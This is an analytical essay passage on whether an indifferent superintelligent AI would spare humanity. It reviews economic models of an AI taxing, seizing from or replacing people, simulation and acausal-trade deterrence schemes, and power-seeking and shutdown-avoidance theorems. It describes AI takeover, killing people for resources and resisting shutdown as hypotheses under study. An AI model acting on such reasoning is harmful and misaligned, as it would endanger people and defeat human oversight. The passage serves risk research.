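Horses could pull as much in 1959 as in 1912, but once tractors were available, most no longer earned more than their feed, shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time cost. Few horses live past 30, so much of the 47-year decline in their numbers could have happened because owners bred fewer of them. An AI could let humanity shrink in the same way without killing anyone. Another commenter attributes the recovery since 1959 to people enjoying riding, but an indifferent AI wouldn't keep people for pleasure.

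The economist Maxwell Tabarrok thinks the comparison with horses is misleading. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* he gives three reasons:

- Engines could replace horses almost completely, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people.
- People can use new technology and machinery to become more productive, and horses can't.
- People own the AIs, and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

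*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) returns to the subject because so many readers had raised the comparison with horses. Tabarrok is writing about jobs in an economy that people still own. His third reason matters a lot there, but it disappears if AIs take over. His second reason also becomes weaker, since an AI could give the best machinery to its own robots. His first reason would help people only if an indifferent AI valued whatever they alone could do. For example, only a human can win a human footrace, but an AI built to make paperclips would have no use for footraces.

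### Enough work, but not enough to live on

People could keep their jobs and still not earn enough to survive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. About a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Fortune (2026) reports the paper's more hopeful conclusion that much human work may never be automated because computing power will go to more important uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal answer to whether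 an AI would keep people around, as people might keep ants around if ants could do useful jobs. But a job that survives in this model can still pay no more than the value of the computing power that could replace the worker.

The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. At the 40 watts per square metre used earlier for solar farms, panels on that land would supply 76 kilowatts, enough to run about 54 GPUs with their cooling. By this rough estimate, the AI would gain more from keeping a person who lived off that land only if that person were more useful to it than 54 GPUs.

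The comparison matters only when land is scarce. While the AI still has empty desert for its solar panels, it gains little by taking a wheat field. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that the economist Noah Smith expects comparative advantage to protect human jobs, except where people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as energy. An AI that kept expanding would eventually compete with people in this way.

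### Four ways to restrain a thief

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when an indifferent AI would still leave people enough to live on. His AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own and produce. He considers four cases.

In the first case, people can still punish the AI. It would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it. People will punish a theft only if they would lose more by ignoring it, so the AI buys the zinc if it expects them to respond and steals it otherwise. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, just as societies don't try to prevent every crime.

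In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each controls its own area, and people can move some of their production from one area to another. An AI that takes everything drives people away, so it may do better to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This works only if at least one rival takes less and the AIs don't agree to stop people from leaving. A race between the AIs could also make them too impatient to skim.

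In the third case, a single AI dominates and people can't leave. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. The AI can keep taking from people each year if it takes only part of what they have, because seizing everything would leave them with less reason to produce anything the next year, and perhaps fewer tools to do it with.

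Whether it does so depends on how patient it is. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first period, s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, and T the tax it could collect in every period instead. With a discount factor of δ, a tax of T collected forever is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

**T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)**

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

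**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)**

Suppose the AI could seize 100 units now and 5 in every later year, or collect 30 in tax every year. It would choose the tax if its discount factor were at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At 0.9, taxing is worth 300 units and seizing 145. At 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 105.

Thompson expects an AI to pass this test easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But such an AI could still doubt that it would keep its territory. If it valued all years equally but saw a 30% chance each year of losing everything to a rival, it would act as if its discount factor were 0.7, and in this example it would seize everything.

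Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson uses the model to warn that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would be more likely to take whatever it could. He also thinks, based on the model, that a patient AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, because people invest more when they know they can keep part of what they make.

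Thompson acknowledges that the AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from them.

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery, and it could gain 8 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values something received at delivery time at 80% or more of the same thing received today. People then keep their promise, because otherwise the AI would come back for whatever they had. A less patient AI ignores them, and they live at subsistence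 level.

People who produce zinc have some bargaining power, because an AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. But it can still steal the mine, so refusing to work is a threat only if the AI needs people to do the work.

### If machines can take people's place

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, people can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his result for a single dominant AI also assumes that an AI that ruins its subjects is left with little income, because nothing takes their place. He justifies this assumption in a footnote using comparative advantage, arguing that the AI's processing power would be better used on problems such as interstellar engineering than on producing zinc.

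The following extension is not part of Thompson's model. Suppose that after seizing everything, the AI can put machines on people's land, and that these yield M in each later period after paying for their upkeep. M replaces s in the comparison, and seizing is better than taxing if

**(1 − δ)S + δM > T**

The left side is a weighted average of S and M. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T. If M is also larger than T, then so is any average of S and M, and the AI does better to seize everything, however patient it is. The table uses the same payoffs as before, 100 for seizing and 30 for taxing.

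| What the machines yield each year | Lowest discount factor at which the AI prefers to tax people |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

With machines that yield 40 a year and a discount factor of 0.99, replacing people is worth 4,060 to the AI and taxing them is worth 3,000.

The AI would have to build the machines before replacing anyone, which could protect people if it is impatient. Suppose building the machines takes 150 units in the first year. Replacing people then leaves the AI 50 units down that year, and benefits it overall only if its discount factor is above 0.89. A more patient AI is therefore more dangerous to people in this case, whereas patience makes them safer in Thompson's model.

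An AI could gain more from machines than from people even if people produced more. Suppose people made 60 units a year and needed 30 to live and keep working. The AI could take the other 30. Machines that made 50 units and used 10 would leave the AI 40, so it would prefer them.

M is probably low at first. It includes only what the AI gains by having people's resources, so it excludes the output of machines that would work just as well in an empty desert. M would rise as the AI built better machines and ran out of empty places to put them. Better tools could also raise what people produce, but the AI could give the same tools to its machines. People would stay ahead only if they could keep turning the same land and energy into more of what the AI wanted than the machines could.

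Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if both sides could enforce the deal at a reasonable cost. But such an AI has no reason to accept payment, since people own nothing it wants.

### An AI that can't trust its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason why an AI might leave people their property. He imagines an economy in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak. A new AI wants to make paperclips but starts with no power. It could create a second AI that specialised in gaining power, but that AI would soon be stronger than its creator and would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI would foresee this and decide not to build the second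 AI.

People have the same problem with AI. If they can't safely build something stronger than themselves that wants different things, perhaps an AI can't either. Gans thinks the AI would still create other AIs to do research, because those couldn't take its resources. It would then have to get its zinc through trade. Salib (2024) similarly argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs' incentives to improve themselves are more complicated than people usually assume.

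Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by creating separate AIs with their own goals. He says the argument fails if one AI can become more capable while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can. A superintelligence might also be much better than people at building helpers that share its goals. Thompson assumes his AI can control any helpers it creates. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans adds that the greater danger may be a person who builds an AI to gain power.

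He also concludes that people can't end up worse off if AIs have to trade for everything. That is doubtful, because AIs that never stole anything could still outbid people for farmland and electricity.

### What an AI could learn from people

An AI might keep people for what it could learn from them. One version of this argument treats learning as compression, or finding patterns that describe data more briefly. Learning helps with almost any goal, so an AI would keep looking for new patterns. It couldn't find them in its own simulations, according to this argument, because those only work out the consequences of what it already knows. Most of the universe is empty space, gas and rock, and Earth is the richest source of complexity that anyone has found.

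Supporters add that the AI would get better data by leaving people alone, because interference would contaminate what it was studying. They point out that people have become more careful about interfering as they have become more powerful. For example, space agencies sterilise Mars probes, and India protects isolated islanders from contact with outsiders.

The claim about simulations is too strong. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and soon beat one of the best chess programs. An agent that knows all the rules can still learn a lot by working out what follows from them. An AI would need outside data to check its beliefs about the real world, but studying metals would help it make paperclips more than studying village life would. And if it did want to study complicated living things, it might learn more from captives it forced to invent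 things, or from organisms it had designed itself.

People might be more useful as evidence about other civilisations. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this point in "Epistle to the Successor", an open letter to future AIs that he hopes will enter their training data. Humans are the only known example of an evolved species with advanced technology. An AI that expected to meet others might want to study humans to learn how such species cooperate, fight and keep promises.

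One objection is that a superintelligence could learn as much about aliens from a good model of humanity as from living people. Defenders answer that any model might miss something, and that keeping people alive would take very few resources. But people might stop a young AI, and even a small increase in its chance of survival from eliminating them could be worth more to it than a slightly better model of aliens it may never meet.

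### Keeping the option open

Chakrabarti also argues that an AI should keep people alive because it might discover a use for them later. It will probably know far more in the future, and extinction is very hard to undo. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would gain 10 units by replacing humanity, but has a 5% chance of discovering a use for living people worth 100 units. If it had to decide once and for all before finding out, it would replace them, because keeping them would be worth only 5 units on average. If it waits until it knows, it can keep people if they turn out to be valuable and replace them if they don't, which is worth an average of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 units. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay reduces its gain by less than 4.5 units.

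In this example, people survive the wait but then have a 95% chance of being replaced. The reason to wait also weakens as the AI learns more. If years of study reduced the chance of a valuable discovery from 5% to 0.1%, waiting would be worth 10.09 units, and the AI would do better not to wait if the delay lost it even 1% of that.

The argument works better for a mature AI that would gain almost nothing by killing people. If sparing humanity takes at most about a billionth of its resources, as Christiano and Greenblatt estimate, a one-in-a-million chance that people would later add a thousandth to those resources would offset that.

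But the AI would also have to count equally small chances that keeping people would set it back. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival that took a thousandth of its resources, that would cancel out an equal chance of gaining the same amount from them. Almost everything also has some option value. Every moon and beetle species is unique, and an AI that kept them all in case they proved useful would have to give up many of its other plans. To favour people, it would need a reason to think them unusually likely to be useful.

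### Whether a copy would do

Option value protects living people only if the AI can't get the same benefit from something smaller. It might keep detailed records and recreate humanity if needed. Suppose that in the example above, restoring people would take 20 units, including the return of their land. The AI could replace them now and gain 10 units, with a 5% chance of gaining another 80 by bringing them back. This plan is worth 14 units on average, almost as much as waiting, and it avoids the delay.

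Chakrabarti replies that restoring people would take a lot of resources, perhaps more than keeping them alive, and that they would be less likely to trust the AI afterwards. Their trust would matter if the AI needed their cooperation. But an AI that could rebuild people from records might also be able to rebuild them without any knowledge of what it had done to them.

Nobody can yet make a complete record of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, based on 1.4 petabytes of images. Imaging a whole brain this way would take more than a million times as much data, and the images still wouldn't show how the brain behaves while it is working. An early superintelligent AI would therefore lose a lot of information by killing people, though a more advanced one might be able to scan them first.

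The AI could also keep a small number of people alive. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, whether the population is a million or 8 billion. But if one person in a million had an ability the AI wanted to study, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including anyone who had it.

Chakrabarti's letter argues partly from rare ability, suggesting that a few humans among billions produce ideas far outside the usual range and that the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible. An AI that believed this would want to keep a larger population. But even a random sample of a million people would have a 63% chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million ability, and the AI could search for such people before deciding whom to keep. It could then learn most of what it wanted to know about humanity even after more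 than 99.9% of people had died.

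## Could simulations, aliens or distant traders give an AI a reason to spare us?

An AI with nothing left to gain from people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The incentive would have to come from a third party (P in the first section's inequality) because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, nobody on Earth could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

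An AI might spare humanity in the hope of a reward from someone testing it in a simulation, from aliens who want humans alive, or from distant agents it can never contact. Even an unlikely reward could be worth more than the resources needed to spare us, which Christiano and Greenblatt estimate at no more than a billionth of what the AI would have. Christiano gives this as one reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*.

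### A test the AI can't rule out

The idea of using simulations to protect people from an AI goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson raised it on an internet message board. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns it into a detailed proposal. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and goes on to settle much of the universe. Matolcsi wants people to spend a small part of that wealth on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it did next. To pass the test, it would have to:

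- stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave people unharmed;
- rewrite its own code so that it would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years;
- do this before it became capable enough to find out whether its world was a simulation.

An AI that passed would receive ten real planets. One that failed would get, at best, a server to run on.

An AI that took over the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't being tested, so it would have the same reason to pass the test. It might later work out that its world was real, but by then it would already have bound itself to leave people alone.

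The simulations would have to fool an AI capable of taking over the world. Matolcsi agrees that people couldn't build them with today's technology. His argument relies on a civilisation that has the resources of whole galaxies and could use real planets under fake stars if computer simulations weren't good enough.

The chance that it is in a simulation could give an AI a reason to spare people even if it considers only what its acts cause. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes causal decision theory as choosing the act with the best likely outcomes while holding fixed whatever you can't control. If the AI is in a simulation, sparing people causes the simulators to give it planets, so causal decision theory counts that reward. But the AI must believe that such tests happen often enough to matter and that the testers reward restraint. It must also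 want something that planets outside the simulation could provide.

### How likely the test has to be

Sparing people pays if

**p × s > c**

where p is the probability that someone is testing the AI, s is the reward for passing, and c is the cost of sparing humanity. Both s and c are shares of what the AI could control if its world were real. (The AI pays c only if its world is real, so the exact condition is p × s > (1 − p) × c. The difference is negligible when p is small.)

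When c is a billionth and the testers offer a ten-thousandth, the AI should spare people if it thinks the chance of a test is more than 1 in 100,000. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one is much less generous, so the AI would need to think the chance is at least 1 in 11.

He estimates that if sparing Earth delayed the AI by a year, the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach. He thinks people would readily offer ten times that.

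The simulators could raise p, the probability that an AI is in a simulation, by running more simulations, but they would have to divide the same total reward among more AIs. For an AI that values every extra planet equally, these effects cancel out. Its incentive to spare us then depends on how many civilisations keep control of their AIs and how much reward each civilisation provides in total.

Soares makes a similar point in the comments on Matolcsi's post, saying that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi would still run many, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way. For example, an AI that mainly wanted to survive might care a lot about whether it was probably in a simulation and very little about owning one more planet.

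### Rewards for killing everyone

Other simulators might reward an AI for destroying humanity. If p₁ and s₁ describe the rewards for restraint and p₂ and s₂ the rewards for destruction, sparing people pays only if

**p₁s₁ − p₂s₂ > c**

Possible rewards for destroying humanity could lead an AI to kill everyone even if they were slightly smaller than the rewards for sparing people. Suppose sparing people would mean giving up a billionth of the AI's resources, but the AI sees a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a thousandth of its resources in return. That chance is worth ten billionths on average, ten times what the AI would give up. But if the possible rewards for destruction were worth 9.5 billionths, the advantage of sparing people would shrink to half a billionth. That is less than the billionth given up, so the AI would do better to kill everyone.

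One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI that had already defeated humanity could simulate young AIs and reward those that simply pursued their goals. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than people would. Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes few resources, but rewarding the AIs inside them takes far more. An AI that values all planets equally gains nothing by giving away ten to get one more. Many people would give up ten extra planets to save Earth, because they care more about it.

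Soares sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi thinks the beings most interested in simulating Earth at this moment would be descendants of humans or of a similar species. If so, they would be somewhat more likely to reward an AI for sparing humans than for meeting some arbitrary demand. But he acknowledges that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all.

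People already face a version of this argument. Another commenter said that anyone who accepts it should avoid offending a "Corvid-god". In this scenario, crows became the dominant species in some other world, and their descendants might now be testing how humans treat crows. Matolcsi doubts that many simulators would bother with such a test. He also notes that some people are shrewd at politics but would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI might be like them.

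### Selling humans to aliens

Trade with aliens would need no special decision theory either, since the AI would hand something over and get something in return. The AI would have to believe it might one day meet aliens who cared about humans and had something to offer. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* observed that there could be many alien civilisations, so a few might care about humans even if most did not.

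The AI might have to wait a long time for a buyer. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light-years away, because closer ones would probably have reached Earth already. If both sides set out now at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. Humans have existed for only about 300,000 years, so a living population would probably evolve into something else before the sale. Brain scans would be easier to store and would not change.

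Whether this protects living people therefore depends on what the buyers want. If they would accept scans, the AI could kill everyone and still have something to sell. If they would offer much more for a species the AI had never harmed, it would have a reason to leave people alone, provided it could guess this before meeting them. Such a buyer might think like Matolcsi, who would give ten planets for leaving humanity alone, but only two if the AI killed everyone and ran their minds as software.

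Kind aliens might also be outbid. Soares expects few of the possible buyers to be humanity's friends, and he thinks the resulting future for people would be strange rather than nice.

Soares and Matolcsi continued their argument in private after Matolcsi proposed a bet. Soares then accepted that some of his objections were wrong and that an AI should take a trade of this kind if the offer was convincing. But he thinks the simulation is an unnecessary complication. Instead of hiding and rewarding an AI with two stars for giving its makers one, the simulators could openly offer the AI one star in exchange for its makers and give the makers the other. Matolcsi would keep some simulations, because they could also influence an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach.

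Aliens might influence an AI without trading with it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may form norms that a superintelligence would be prudent to follow. An AI that expected the host to punish it for killing its makers would have a reason to spare them. But these norms might not favour humans, and Bostrom warns against caring only about the welfare of life on Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would reason alike.

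### Trading without contact

Some agents may be too far away for any signal to reach them, or may live in a separate universe. A causal reasoner would ignore them because it couldn't affect them. Evidential decision theory, in Isaacs and Levinstein's summary, doesn't hold anything fixed. It favours the act that would lead you to expect the best outcomes, even if the act is only a sign of those outcomes and doesn't cause them.

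In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side chooses whether to attack the other. If an AI plays against an exact copy of itself, a causal reasoner still attacks. An evidential reasoner expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares the payoff of 3,000 from peace with the 1,000 it would get if both attacked, and keeps the peace. Even if the other player isn't an exact copy, peace is better for an evidential reasoner that thinks there is more than a 71% chance the other player will choose as it does.

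Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this to a universe large enough to contain many agents with similar reasoning. If the AI does something those agents value, this is evidence that they are doing things it values, even if it never learns who they are. Christiano thinks this could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares replied that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, but he did not explain why in that reply.

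An AI that has taken over probably reasons most like other AIs that have taken over, and those may care nothing for humans. To gain by sparing people, it would need its choice to be evidence about agents who do care, such as successful human or alien civilisations, but they would be deciding from a very different position.

In acausal trade, each side works out what the other wants and would do, and does the other a favour only if it predicts a favour in return. In a world where humanity lost, an AI might spare people because it predicted that people in a world where humanity won would build paperclips for it. Matolcsi regards his proposal as essentially this trade, with simulations added so that it might also work on an AI that considers only what its actions cause.

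An updateless AI might also accept the trade. Such an AI follows the plan it would have chosen before learning which world it was in, including whether it or humanity would win. But highly intelligent AIs may not all adopt the same decision theory. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact of the matter about which one is right.

Timing could also be a problem. A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that the AI has the most to lose from its choices during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant agents. If its choice didn't depend on theirs, they would have no reason to reward it.

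### Who can afford to pay

An acausal trade moves resources around without creating any. If people give an AI ten planets as a reward, they can't use those planets for anything else. How much each successful civilisation would have to give depends on how many fail. If a fraction f succeed and each gives a share S of its resources, the AIs gain from the trade only if f × S is greater than (1 − f) × c, where c is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing its creators. The table assumes that c is a billionth and that every civilisation and AI has equal resources.

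| Civilisations that keep control of AI | Share each must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | A billionth |
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | About a millionth |
| 1 in a million | About a thousandth |
| 1 in a billion | Nearly everything |

Soares thinks that success may be very rare among the worlds most likely to help us. These worlds are branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting as chance events turn out differently. The outcome may already be almost fixed, even though nobody knows which way, so someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success isn't claiming that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today.

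If success required 75 fair coin flips to come up heads, failed branches would outnumber successful ones by about 4 × 10²² to 1. Soares calculates that the survivors could barely buy a single star for each failed branch, even with everything they had. According to the table, with only 30 flips they still couldn't cover a billionth of each failed branch's resources.

Matolcsi answers that the people who trade for our survival could live in branches that split off much earlier, even 200 years ago. Soares agrees that 75 well-chosen coin flips would very likely be enough to save humanity if they started 50 years ago, since chance would by then have produced different people. But people in those branches would have many more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to favour ours. Matolcsi thinks this matters little, because there would also be more successful branches to contribute resources.

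The survivors would have to know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Simulation would help because the simulators could examine the AI they were simulating and offer it what it wanted.

They would also have to be willing to give up some of their resources, and Soares guesses that they would find better uses for them. Matolcsi has promised to contribute if he lives to see such a future and no serious new objection appears. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thinks the adult would usually keep it if the child had asked for only one part in a hundred million of the fortune.

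These incentives are weakest while the AI is fighting for control. If killing a billion people raised its chance of winning by one in a million, it would gain a thousand times as much as it would later give up by sparing Earth. Matolcsi would give less to an AI that had killed more people, but he accepts that a few planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance of ruling the universe. He thinks it would use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win, though he doesn't expect it to drop them on Papua New Guinea for no reason.

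## Would AIs with different goals all reach the same answer?

A reward from aliens or simulators would sway only an AI that wanted it. The argument for restraint, however, implies that AIs with almost any goal would converge on leaving people alone. The researchers who developed the idea of convergence instead expected AIs with very different goals to take as much as they could.

### The informal case for taking everything

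In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AIs would try to protect themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

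Bostrom also considers whether an AI without competitors would stop acquiring resources once it had enough to run its own mind. People often accumulate wealth for status, which such an AI wouldn't need. He thinks it would continue because it could turn spare matter and energy into faster computers, backups and defences. Once it had built one self-copying probe, it could also settle much of the reachable universe with little further effort, so even a slight benefit would justify doing so.

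That reasoning works best for empty space, since people on Earth might resist or be useful to the AI.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the informal case into a mathematical model. One of their targets is the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would simply leave humanity alone. The model works as follows:

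1. The universe consists of separate regions, and people live in one of them.
2. An agent has a pool of resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter. At each step it divides them among the regions.
3. What it can do in a region depends on what it sends there. Its actions change the region and may use up or produce resources.
4. The agent gives each region's final state a score and chooses the plan with the highest total.

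The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts into a region and produces something extra. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the human region, the region offers a cheap lunch, the agent can supply the resources to start it, and the extra resources would help the agent elsewhere. Then all of the agent's best plans take something from the human region.

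This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as

**V − u > Δ**

where V is the score the agent can reach in all the other regions with the extra resources, u is the best it can do there without them, and Δ is the most that anything happening in the human region could change its score. Suppose an AI could reach a score of 1,000,000 without Earth's resources and 1,000,001 with them. It would take from Earth even if it cared about what happened there by half a unit. The million units available elsewhere make no difference.

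But the theorem shows only that the agent takes something, and a single solar panel in an empty desert would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how much more it might take. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a bit and spends a unit to flip one, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region, and the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, it burns every bit there or all but one. If it does care about the human region, it flips or burns the 0s there, leaving at most one. So even an agent that cares about the human region rearranges it to suit its own preferences, which may be nothing like those of the people living there.

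These results depend on generous assumptions about how easily the agent can extract resources and how little people can resist. Formally, each step of a cheap lunch has to return everything the agent put in, so a solar farm that takes a year to generate the energy used to build it counts only if a step lasts at least a year. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never risks losing a war. People can destroy what the agent sends into their region, but they can't attack anything it keeps elsewhere, because regions affect one another only through the resources the agent gets from them. The agent judges only the final state, so it has no reason to hurry.

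A young AI that people could bomb or unplug doesn't fit this description, but a mature superintelligence fits it much better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an indifferent AI would leave people alone if stripping Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible because people already get a surplus from Earth quite easily. This surplus is weak evidence about the resources a war would use, since extracting timber and coal doesn't require overcoming an opponent, but their argument is reasonable once people can no longer resist effectively.

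The model also allows for trade, but only for as long as that brings in more than taking what people have.

### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that we can predict so much about an AI whose goals we don't know. Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI might benefit from having Earth's resources without finding it worthwhile to acquire them.

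Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and picks her desires at random. On average, she likes every possible world equally. Her liking for any one world is as likely to be above that average as below it by the same amount, and it is independent of her liking for any other. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. A gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so it is less likely than a sure thing to be either her favourite or her least favourite. In one of his examples with three options, this bias makes her probabilities of choosing them 38%, 33% and 29%.

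She also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait and choose from four others. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits 80% of the time. She tends to keep her desires, too. If changing them would commit her to one outcome, while keeping them would let her choose between two others, she keeps them about two times in three.

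We can't tell from these biases whether Sia would spare people. Killing them might remove a threat to her future choices, but dealing with other agents also creates choices, so a world without people might offer her fewer. A bias towards more choices could also make her less likely to survive. Suppose she can either stop, or play Russian roulette and be offered the same choice again if she lives. The bias would make her more likely to play.

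An action can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

However, Sia's random desires cover every detail of the world, including whether people live, so she is as likely to want people alive for their own sake as to want them dead. Gallow's results show how little we can predict about an AI if we know nothing about its desires. An AI that cares only about paperclips is indifferent to people, and the results don't show that it would leave Earth alone.

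Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. Instrumental reasons depend on what promotes an agent's goals, and philosophers disagree about what "promotes" means. Some accounts define it by how likely the goal becomes, and others by how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that it is not true on either kind of account that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost every goal. If so, Bostrom's general claim lacks support. But a particular AI would still act on its own estimate of what it would gain from Earth, whether or not philosophers would say it had a reason to.

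### Counting options

The AI researcher Alexander Turner makes the most detailed mathematical case for convergence in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He studies agents that move between states of the world and collect a reward in each. He proves that in a range of situations, under most reward functions (the rules that assign those rewards), the best-performing agent stays active and keeps its options open.

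As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stay on and end up in whichever of three other states it likes best. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer being switched off only one time in four, and with 99 other states, only one time in 100. Turner extends the result to many agents that choose imperfectly, and shows that the share of goals that favour seeking power rises with the amount of power at stake.

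The theorems cover most possible reward functions, but they may not cover most AIs that people will build, because developers choose and train for particular reward functions. They also require certain symmetries in the agent's environment, like the interchangeable states in the example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions about goals, usually that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

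Tarsney tries to avoid that assumption. His agent can rank final outcomes in any way, and it chooses whatever gives the best result on average. He assumes that we have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any set of preferences, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that the agent can bring about.

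If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, almost any agent will choose it, and will even take some risk to get it. But most real choices give the agent some new abilities and take away others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with randomly chosen goals will choose.

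To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it give one outcome a 50% chance, leaving the other three at about 17% each. The table shows how much each position is worth to two different agents.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 50% |
|---|---|---|
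| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other wants the best chance of the one good outcome. They would not agree that either position gives more power.

This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless trying to get it would badly set back their goals or they already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney therefore thinks we could learn a lot from convergence about a superintelligence that might come to dominate the world, but relatively little about one among many powerful rivals. Bostrom likewise warns that rivals complicate his conclusions in ways that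 nobody fully understands.

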